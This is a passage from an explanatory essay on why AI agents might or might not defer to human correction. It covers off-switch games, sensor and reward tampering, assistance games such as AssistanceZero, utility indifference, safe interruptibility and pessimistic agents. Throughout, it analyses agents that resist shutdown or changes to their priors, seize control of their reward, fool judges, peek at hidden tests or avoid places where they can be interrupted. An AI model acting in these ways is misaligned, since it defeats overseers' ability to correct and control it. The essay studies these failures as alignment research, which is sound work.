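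If the agent loses with an honest sensor, B and C, the probabilities of a reading of 1, are both 1/3, so the condition allows this action. If it loses with a fixed sensor, B is 1 and C is still 1/3, so the condition forbids it. Everitt and Hutter prove that the expected utility of each remaining action depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's current beliefs about utility. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

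The agent can still learn, but it cannot choose what it will learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. The condition is closely related to Armstrong and colleagues' requirement that the learning process as a whole be unriggable.

In a toy experiment with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, a standard agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum reading. Under most settings, the constrained agent had only honest sensors to choose from. The designers must give the agent beliefs about utility that match its predictions about honest readings, but they don't have to foresee how it might tamper with its sensors. In the experiment, the agent could work out these beliefs from two states known to be honest. The proof covers a single action followed by a single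 reward, and it doesn't rule out falsification by accident or by someone else.

However, value reinforcement learning leaves the agent little reason to defer. In its model, an honest reading is the true utility of the state, so V is zero. Once the agent has seen the reading, nobody can tell it anything more about what that state was worth. The consistency condition can keep the signal honest as evidence, but deference also depends on the agent suspecting that even an honest signal leaves something out.

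### When the agent has learned enough

The agent's doubts about V can shrink too, because people reveal what they care about. Suppose the agent learns V from the owner's reaction to the first day of a new plan. Over 100 days, the gain from asking her beforehand then falls from 8.3 back to 0.083, just as it did when the agent could see its whole payoff. An agent trained on a lot of human writing may not need the first day, since it can probably guess what most shop owners think about cheating customers.

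Milli and colleagues studied a robot that follows the same pattern, obeying less as it learns from a person's orders. They prove that the best such robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational, and they regard some disobedience as desirable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether such disobedience is a strength or a flaw of this approach to shutdown, citing Milli and colleagues for the first view and Ryan Carey for the second.

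Arbital's problem of fully updated deference is the strongest case for calling it a bug. Suppose an AI system is undecided between two utility functions. It could score 100 if it knew which was right, but a compromise scores only 50 under either. People would score 60 if it shut down and left the task to them. The system prefers shutdown to compromise. But if it can stay on and find out which function is right while losing fewer than 40 points, it prefers that to both.

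Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it that it should let them switch it off because they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks for the colour, they say red, and it no longer has a reason to defer to them. The AI correctly learned the preference it was uncertain about, but it was never uncertain about its goal of making paperclips.

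The post also reports an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised the problem. Russell argued that the AI would still allow itself to be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper, and stressed that it would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually. He also rejected the complaint that learning human values merely moves the problem up a level, arguing that someone who has to find the square root of a huge number makes real progress by writing down a correct algorithm instead of guessing. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule leads to the wrong utility function, the AI's best course is still to extract what it needs from people and then pursue that function.

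The end of deference is a serious problem only if the agent converges on something other than U, as Hadfield-Menell implied on AXRP. In that case, slow convergence helps if people notice the error while the agent still has doubts. Arbital argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would not give them that chance, and would resist even attempts to change its prior.

That prediction holds only if the agent is very capable and can do something about the off switch before its doubts are gone. A weaker agent may well defer for as long as people are still correcting its prior. For a stronger agent, Arbital suggests looking for a kind of uncertainty in which the agent believes that its own reasoning about U will reach the wrong answer even after it has taken people's objections into account. The entry compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor has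 told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the fatal one. It doesn't give a worked-out design for an agent with this kind of uncertainty.

### When the prior is wrong

The gap example shows how a wrong prior removes the incentive to defer. Suppose the agent believes that V has a standard deviation of 0.5, when the correct value is 2. It expects to gain only 0.004 from asking, so it acts alone if asking carries a penalty of even 0.01. The owner would have gained 0.396 from being asked. If the prior leaves out V, the agent is certain that U equals G and treats every refusal of a profitable plan as the owner's mistake. It then behaves like an agent whose goal is profit, even though its designers told it to maximise the owner's utility.

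In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example of a programmer's mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 to a person, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 depending on her goal parameter θ. Both values of θ are equally likely, and she knows which is right. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a sign error, which makes it value the risky action at 54 when the true value is −50. The faulty robot rates the risky action above the safe one under both values of θ, so no order can make it choose the safe one. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The highest possible payoff is 2, so the person does better not to use the robot at all.

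Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty robot still has no incentive to. If the programmers force the robot to obey that one command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. She then gets 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the average is negative again if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown isn't reliable either. A large reward makes the sound robot shut down too, and a reward that only offsets what the robot loses by shutting down fails as soon as it can gain a little by avoiding the button.

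Carey traces the failure to the earlier theorems' assumption that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given what it has seen. Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper makes the same kind of assumption. A shutdown button is most useful when something else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of possible actions all being right. Carey would prefer a small module, with code simple enough for programmers to verify, that checks for shutdown commands and can override everything else.

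Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to obey if that order were the only one it had seen. The robot has no prior and adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders, so it should agree with almost any first order that some set of preferences could justify. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something the person cares about, and it keeps obeying. In simulations where the model was missing features, this robot did better than one without the check, and it did equally well when no features were missing.

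The check catches only errors that lead to orders the robot's model did not predict. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the model predicts her orders perfectly. When the trial period ends, the robot starts to carry out the bad one. An agent that observes only a few environmental signals could easily make this mistake, since two plans with the same profit and step count look identical to it.

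Any design, including Carey's module, can fail because of errors in its own code. But an agent that defers because of its beliefs needs many things to be right at once, including its beliefs about things the designers never considered. Giving it a broader prior helps, as Milli and colleagues found when they added irrelevant features, but the agent then asks the person more questions, many of them unnecessary.

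### Whether the signal could be the goal after all

The agent's prior may be wrong about the signal itself. People send a reward to indicate that something in the world has gone well, and the agent has to work out what went well. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that". Such an agent has a reason to take control of its own reward.

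The reasoning is the same as for the lava. As long as the sensor works properly, a good result and a high reading occur together, so both hypotheses predict every reading equally well. Both also predict a high reading if the agent tampers with the sensor to get one. They differ only on whether that reading was worth having, which no reading can show. Evidence from the signal therefore leaves the agent's relative belief in the two hypotheses unchanged from its prior.

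How much this matters for deference depends on that prior and on how high the agent can push the reading. In the earlier example with a reading of 5, Δ was −1.5 for an agent that pursued the reading and 6 for one that treated it as evidence. For an agent that gives probability p to the reading being the goal,

Δ = 6·(1 − p) − 1.5·p = 6 − 7.5p,

if both hypotheses measure value on the same scale. It waits for the person as long as p is below 80%. But if the same action produced a reading of 1,000, it would wait only if p were below about 2%. A small suspicion that the signal is the goal is harmless in an agent with little influence over the signal and dangerous in one that can raise it without limit.

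A designer can reply that the prior can settle the question instead of the evidence. If the agent starts out certain that people care about the world and not about the reading, p is zero and stays there. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that has to work out the meaning of the reward for itself, whereas an assistance game specifies from the start how people's choices relate to what they want. The reply is good in a model where the designer can write down both hypotheses and delete one, but this is harder to do in a neural network. Everitt and Hutter recognise that some utility functions directly favour a falsified sensor, and they consider functions that depend only on the rest of the world. To build in such a function, a designer would have to know which part of the agent's internal state represents the sensor. Everitt and Hutter doubt that anyone could identify that part reliably when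 the representation is opaque.

Their consistency condition gives some protection without this knowledge. Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that the reading is the goal, and no other hypothesis gives a state with a fixed sensor the maximum value. Then C for the maximum reading is 0.1 and B is 1, so the agent may not fix the sensor. But the condition only forbids the action. An agent that thinks the reading may be the goal could still expect to gain from fixing the sensor, so it would have a reason to look for a way around the rule.

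## Training on environmental reward while hiding the goal from the agent

The designs so far depend on an agent holding the right beliefs about a signal it can see. A designer can instead hide the signal from the agent. A program still computes the reward, but the reward depends on a goal parameter, θ, that a person can observe and the agent cannot, so the agent has to learn about its reward from what the person does.

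### A building task with a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the blueprint of a house. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions in total, though few are valid at any one time.

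The blueprint is θ. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The houses come from a dataset of houses that volunteers designed and built as they liked. The houses are regular enough that someone who watches one wall go up can guess much of the next. The assistant trains on one set of houses and is tested on another.

To compute the reward, a program counts the fewest placements and removals that would turn the current structure into the blueprint. Both players gain a point when either of them lowers that count by one, and both lose a point when either raises it by one. Without discounting, each player's points for a whole game equal the total progress towards the blueprint. Placing a wrong block loses a point and breaking it earns the point back, so the players lose only time on a mistake they correct. The assistant's record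 of the game includes the blocks and both players' moves, but no rewards.

### How the assistant learns to plan

If the person's way of playing is fixed, the game becomes a planning problem for one agent with incomplete information. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it, but the assistant ended up contributing nothing to the house. They think this is because PPO had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a noisy reward that also depended on the person's moves. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking a block usually lost a point, so the assistant learned to do little of either.

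Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which plans by tree search: it simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns, but here both depend on things the assistant cannot see. So a neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

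- a probability for each move the assistant could make
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for each cell, a probability for each type of block the blueprint might have there
- a probability for each move the person might make next

At each simulated step, the search chooses a move for the assistant, draws one for the person from the network's prediction, and adds both to the history. It then averages the reward over the possible blueprints:

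R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)·p(θ | h′),

where aᴴ and aᴿ are the two moves, s is the current state, h is the history before them and h′ is the history that includes them. Averaging over a fixed belief would make the assistant behave as if it had no doubts. But the belief here changes with each simulated human move, so the search can discover that watching the person first and building afterwards earns more than building at once.

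Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network. Each adjustment moves the first output towards the moves that the search favoured, the second towards the rewards that followed, and the two predictions towards the actual blueprint and the person's actual moves. The training program therefore uses the blueprint to correct the network, but the assistant has to play without seeing it. A version of the network without memory contributed nothing, while the full version built about a quarter of the house.

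The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 games, with an experienced player assisting in half of the games, and compared eight simulated people with the recordings. After ten minutes of building alone, real people had finished 80% of a house on average. Simulated people trained only to earn reward had finished 99% or more, and the best imitator of the recorded moves had finished 41%, probably because small errors accumulate. The one they chose, which combines imitation with tree search, had finished 75%.

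### Results with simulated and real people

The first three rows below use a simulated person based on imitation alone, and the other four use the one that also searches.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
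| Predicts the person's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant that predicts the next action resembles a code-completion tool, and the one that imitates an expert resembles a chat model after its first stage of fine-tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with training on human ratings. They thought individual actions would be hard to rate, since more than half of an assistant's actions are usually just movement.

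After training, AssistanceZero did as well with search turned off, using only the network's move probabilities. The trained assistant doesn't have to work out the value of waiting each time, because the network has learned when to wait.

They then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants were not told which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

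### Questions that nobody programmed

Earlier work had shown that an assistant trained this way can learn to ask questions. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of programs to collect objects on a small grid. The pair earned a point for each object of the wanted kind and lost a point for each of the other kind. Only one program, the principal, was told which kind was wanted, and neither was shown any reward until the task was over.

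In the basic version, the principal earned 4.0 points alone and the pair earned 4.6, compared with 4.9 when the assistant also knew the goal. When each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.4, the principal earned 1.2 alone and the pair earned 3.6. The principal then hardly moved, and the assistant could learn the goal even by watching it stand still. When both could see only the neighbouring cells, the assistant followed the principal until a move revealed the goal.

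The assistant learned to ask questions in a version with a single object, where it knew the goal in only half the tasks. When it didn't know the goal, it asked by moving to where the principal could see it. The principal walked until the object was in view, then took one more step towards the object only if the assistant should collect it.

This is close to the off-switch game. If the object is equally likely to be wanted or unwanted, collecting it without asking is worth 0 on average, while collecting it only after a yes is worth 0.5. In the experiment, the assistant earned 0.5 from collecting, and the principal's moves lost 0.1.

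### Which of these behaviours are deference

In these games the assistant has no off switch to disable, so the test of deference is whether it leaves choices about the task to the person. Digging out a foundation or finishing a roof is helpful but not deferential, because the assistant acts on its own estimate of what she wants. Waiting is closer to deference. If a block belongs in the house with probability p, placing it has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so an assistant that expected to learn nothing more would place it whenever p was above 1/2. If the assistant waits even though p is above 1/2, because the person is about to show what belongs there, it leaves that choice to her for the moment.

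Corrections are harder to classify. In one game that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, the assistant built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. It could have put her block back. Suppose it was 70% sure that the top layer belonged in the house. Suppose also that a person has a 2% chance of breaking a block that belongs and a 50% chance of breaking one that doesn't. After she breaks one, the probability that the layer belongs is

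0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 8.5%.

Putting the block back is then worth −0.83, and breaking another in the same layer is worth +0.83. But if the assistant had been 99.9% sure, its confidence would have fallen only to 97.6%, and it would have put the block back. The assistant treats the correction as evidence, which strong enough confidence can outweigh, so it appears to defer only when it has enough doubt.

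Because the reward is shared, the assistant earns a point for a correct block whoever places it, so it has no reason to keep the person from building. The best version of PPO lacked this protection because its reward counted only the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting and then doing the work itself. A designer who credits an agent only with its own share of sales or repairs would create the same incentive.

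### Paying to see the reward

A designer can also penalise the agent for observing its reward. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that sees the reward for its current action only if it accepts a query cost, c. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it never sees, minus the query costs. The aim is to reduce human labour or expensive measurements, such as medical tests in a clinical trial. According to *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), a person need not supply a reward that the agent can already predict.

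An ideal agent looks at its reward when it expects the information to be worth more than c, the amount deducted for looking. Take the repeated choice from earlier, where an action is either always worth 10, with probability 0.7, or always worth −20, with probability 0.3. Over n rounds, an agent that never looks expects n. One that looks in the first round, and stops if the action is worth −20, expects 1 + 7(n − 1) − c, so looking gains it 6(n − 1) − c. If c is 20, the agent looks only if n is at least 5, and it never looks twice, because the first look shows what the action is worth in every round.

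If rewards were noisy, the agent would need more readings but would still eventually stop querying. Krueger and colleagues argue that when an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with fixed average rewards, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good, because a round without a query leaves the agent with the same information and less time to use it. Deciding when to stop is difficult. A single reading rarely changes which action looks best, so an agent that considers only the next reading stops too early. Their rule estimates how many readings in a row it would take to change which action looks best. The agent queries only if the total penalty for those readings is low compared with the loss it expects from settling on the action that currently looks best.

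Monitored Markov decision processes, which Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced in 2024, are more general. The monitor has its own states and rules, so the agent might, for example, see its reward only in areas with instruments. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the monitor always shows the reward. At the other extreme, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task "hopeless" if the agent can never see any reward. The building game would be hopeless for an assistant alone, but it can learn from a person's moves because they depend on the blueprint. In a monitored process, people can affect which rewards the agent sees, but the agent doesn't treat their other behaviour as evidence about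 its goal.

Asking for a reward reading is different from accepting correction. The reading comes after the action, when any harm has already happened, and the person who supplies it has no power to stop the agent. The agent also decides when to ask. In the example where each query carries a penalty of 20 and four rounds remain, the agent never queries and acts in every round, despite a 30% chance that each one loses 20. In the *Beyond Optimism* task, where monitoring carries a penalty, the best policy is to go straight to the goal with the monitor off, because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. Such an agent has no reason to behave worse when it is unsupervised, but once it is confident, it also has no reason to seek further supervision.

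### What can now be computed or guaranteed

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which a person can always steer the robot towards her goal, and gives a fast method for solving them. The paper begins with a game in which she can't always steer the robot.

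A person and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the person goes first. She wants the new blocks either both at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Each new block earns a point if it is in a right place and loses one if it isn't.

Suppose the robot gives the first goal a probability of 25%. A *literal* robot assumes that the human plays as if she were building alone. In that case, she would always place her block at the side under the first goal and would do so half the time under the second. If she places it there, the probability of the first goal rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%, so the robot puts its block on top. If she puts hers on top instead, the robot is sure that she has the second goal and puts its block at the side. Either way, she can't get both blocks at the side. This happens whenever the robot starts out giving the first goal less than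 a one-in-three chance, however rational it assumes she is.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the human chooses her move with its reaction in mind. If she wanted the second shape, she would put her block on top, because even a literal robot understands that. So if she puts it at the side, she must want the first shape. If the robot assumes she is fully rational, it draws this conclusion whatever it believed before.

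Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the method is optimal when each goal has its own signals and signalling never reduces the reward. The computing time is then proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

The result depends on the person using the signals. The next table gives the expected points in the example, calculated from the game's rewards.

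| | Person chooses her move as a signal | Person plays as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.25 |

The pragmatic robot sometimes builds the wrong shape for a person who puts her block at the side without intending a signal. In this example, it does better on average than the literal robot only if more than a third of people signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even when its model of them is inaccurate. That is a good defence if the person can learn the signals, because she can then get either shape, which the literal robot never allows.

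*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* considers games played over many rounds, where the person's goal may change between rounds. It compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of rules, one for how the person acts on each goal and one for how the assistant responds to each of her actions. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ such pairs. Over many rounds, the paper's efficient algorithms achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

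The method treats the assistant's rule as a codebook with one response for each action the person might take. The person picks the action whose response best suits her current goal. Each new entry adds less value as the codebook grows, which makes a good codebook quick to find. While both players learn, the person rarely changes her rule and the assistant adapts quickly.

The guarantee holds only if the person also follows the paper's algorithm, which real people won't do exactly. It also assumes her sequence of goals doesn't depend on how the game goes, so it doesn't cover a user whose preferences change in response to the assistant. The computing time grows with the number of goals, so the method couldn't handle the 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints directly.

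### Where the method breaks down

Real people differ from the simulated ones that an assistant trains with. Woodward and colleagues paired their assistants with ten people, who averaged 4.2 points with help and 3.8 alone. With their simulated partners, the assistants had earned 4.6. The shortfall came from the 12% of games in which the assistant inferred the wrong goal, and people with an assistant averaged 4.7 in the rest. Woodward and colleagues attribute such errors to habits that the assistant and its simulated partner developed together, and they suggest training each assistant with many different partners. In Minecraft, the assistants that trained with purely reward-seeking simulated people did worst with the other simulated people.

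The same problem can weaken a correction. If the simulated person in the wall example had a 20% chance of breaking a block that belonged, the assistant would still be 48% sure of the layer after a correction, so it would be almost indifferent about putting the block back.

The designer must also be able to write down the possible goals. Every blueprint in Minecraft is a finished house, so no value of θ means "stop here" or "leave the roof to me". If the person put down her tools because she had changed her mind, the assistant would have no reason to stop building. Even a very large set of goals can omit something people care about, which is the gap V again.

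Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to extend the method to language models. The goals would be written task descriptions, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the user if the judge saw through the deception. But the judge's verdict would determine the assistant's reward, so the assistant would gain by fooling the judge. For coding, they suggest judging the work by tests, some of which the user can't see, so that the assistant looks for bugs the user would miss. That should produce better code, but the assistant would learn nothing about those bugs from the user's approval, so the bugs would give it no reason to wait for that approval.

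Hiding the goal also gives the agent a reason to look for it. In the original two-outcome example, waiting for a person who is right 90% of the time is worth 5.7, while knowing the action's value in advance is worth 7, so the agent would gain 1.3 by finding out. A coding agent with access to the machine that stores its hidden tests has the same incentive, so the designer has to secure the tests rather than trust the agent not to look.

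Continued learning is the most serious difficulty for the long-running agents that Silver and Sutton propose. If the Minecraft assistant could see its score while the person stood still, it could find the right contents of any cell within reach by trying the nine kinds of block in turn, and would no longer need to watch her. Freezing the network's weights after training doesn't prevent this if the network still receives the score as input, because a network with memory can learn from the score during a single game.

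In the repeated game with the 63% guarantee, the assistant sees its reward after every round but still needs the person, because her goal may have changed by the next one. Woodward and colleagues updated their programs between tasks, and questions remained useful because the next task could have a different goal. A fitness assistant that serves one user for years is different because her goals change slowly. Even if it learned from its scores only overnight, it would gradually learn most of what she could tell it.

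## Deference from caution or fixed rules instead of uncertainty about goals

A designer who can't hide an agent's environmental reward from it for years can let the agent see and pursue that reward, and seek deference from a source other than uncertainty about goals. The agent might plan for the worst case, and so stay close to what people have already tried. Or the designer might remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown, reward it separately for waiting, or limit how far ahead it plans.

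The important difference between these designs is whether the agent prefers to let a person decide or is indifferent. An agent with a positive deference incentive, Δ, will give up some reward to let the person decide. If Δ is zero, the agent will bypass the person for even a small advantage.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that knows its goal is to earn reward but is unsure how the world works. The agent considers many world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. The robot in inverse reward design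 also planned for the worst case, but it was unsure what people want.

The agent can let a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, choose an action for it. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were accurate. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero.

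Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant gives 80% probability to a model in which a new process earns 0.9 and 20% to one in which it earns 0.1. The existing process earns 0.5 in both. The new process averages 0.74, so an ordinary agent would adopt it. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent considers both models and keeps the existing process. With β at 0.7, it considers only the first model and switches. Now suppose the agent with β at 0.9 believes the mentor would choose the new process, and the random margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent draws the favourable model 80% of the time, and in 20% of those cases the mentor's advantage of 0.4 exceeds the margin, so the agent hands control to the mentor 16% of the time.

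Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. Take any event E that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

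1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant c compares this with the prior probability of a gloomier model, in which everything is the same until E happens and all rewards are zero afterwards. No observation can tell the two models apart before E has happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the gloomy one into account, and either avoids E or lets the mentor decide.

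The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. E could be disabling the off switch. If nobody has done that and the mentor wouldn't, the agent probably won't either. The theorem also covers losses that the reward leaves out. An agent rewarded only for lower carbon dioxide levels has no reason to avoid turning the sky orange, but a pessimistic one would avoid it because it has never happened before.

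The threshold β may have to be very close to 1. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a while at first raises w, and with w close to 1, a β of 0.99999 would be enough. The proofs also assume that the agent considers the true world-model and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The performance results hold only in the limit, and nobody could compute the agent's choices unless its set of models were very simple.

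This agent seeks the mentor's judgement only as a way to earn more reward. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Suppose the mentor is a shop owner who charges a high price (heads) half the time and a low price (tails) the other half, out of fairness to poorer customers. Both prices have precedents, so the safety theorem doesn't apply, and the agent ends up charging the high price more often than the owner does. This caution protects people from new harms, but it doesn't make the agent respect a concern that its reward omits.

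### Compensating an agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would gain nothing by preventing it.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study the same idea with a shutdown button. They want a corrigible system to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and to build the same behaviour into any new systems it creates.

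One way to try to meet these requirements is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Consider the earlier agent that knew its action would produce a reading of 5 and expected the person to stop it 30% of the time. Without compensation, acting was worth 5 and waiting 3.5. If the agent receives a compensation of 5 for shutdown, waiting is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5, so Δ is zero. With a compensation of 4, waiting is worth 4.7 and the agent bypasses her. With 6, waiting is worth 5.3, but the agent earns more from shutdown than from finishing its work, so it has a reason to alarm her into pressing the button.

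Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends giving an agent a preference for shutdown. Such an agent will press its own off button if it gains access to it, so an escape from human control would end in shutdown. Goldstein considers the objection that the agent would manipulate people into switching it off, and argues that this problem is not so serious.

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the AI should want to preserve the shutdown switch and should not want to prevent or cause its use. Exact compensation doesn't meet the first requirement, because an agent that is equally well off with or without a shutdown gains nothing from a working switch. If maintaining the switch lowers its reward by 0.01, it will let the switch fail.

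Compensation can also make bad plans attractive. Suppose a plan will earn the agent 10 with probability 70% and −20 with probability 30%, and the person will stop it in the bad case. If the compensation equals what the plan earns when she allows it, waiting for her decision is worth 10 whatever she decides. Under the same rule, a plan that earns 11 with probability 1% and −20 otherwise would be worth 11, so the agent would choose it even though she is almost certain to stop it. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that any of the proposals they analysed met all their requirements.

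### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

An agent that learns by trial and error may change its behaviour because people have interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider bringing in boxes more important.

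Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, the robot has to follow another policy, such as going back inside. The robot is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to choose as though nobody would interrupt it again.

This depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, calculated from the reward r and the next state s′:

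- Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the robot is outside, where carrying in a box earns 1 and returning without one earns 0. This example ignores discounting and later trips. An interruption forces the robot to return without a box. Q-learning still values the trip at 1, because carrying in a box is still the best action there. Sarsa uses the forced action in its target, so half of its targets are 0 and it values the trip at 0.5. The Q-learning robot keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot stays inside to sort boxes for 0.6. To fix Sarsa, the designer replaces the forced action in the target with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

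For Q-learning to reach the right estimates, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. If an interruption always took effect in some state, the agent might never learn what reward its other actions there would bring. The theorem therefore allows a button press to fail occasionally, with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out the permanent damage that an emergency button may be needed to prevent. Orseau and Armstrong extend the idea to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

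They also show that an agent that plans for interruptions can end up avoiding places where people could stop it. In their example, the agent can earn 0.9 per step where nobody can interrupt it, or 1 per step by a route through a place where somebody can. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, these choices are worth 1.8 and 2 if nobody interrupts. If attempts to interrupt it succeed at least half the time, the second choice is worth at most 1.75, so the agent always takes the first.

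Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption about what it should want. But if the reward leaves out something people care about, the agent ignores evidence of the omission. A shop owner who stops the agent's pricing plan on Monday would have to stop it again on Tuesday. An agent that learned from her interruptions might drop the plan, but it might also learn to avoid her.

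### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes Δ positive by rewarding the agent for waiting. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five components. The weights in this example suit a task reward that is always between −20 and 20.

| Component | What earns or loses points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the person, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 300 |
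| Switch access | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works | 200 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 150 |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing how well the agent could achieve other goals | 100 |
| Task | The environmental reward | 1 |

The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for breaking a rule. If B is the largest possible task reward and any impact penalty is a full point, Nayebi's conditions are

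α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅ and α₄ > 2B·α₅,

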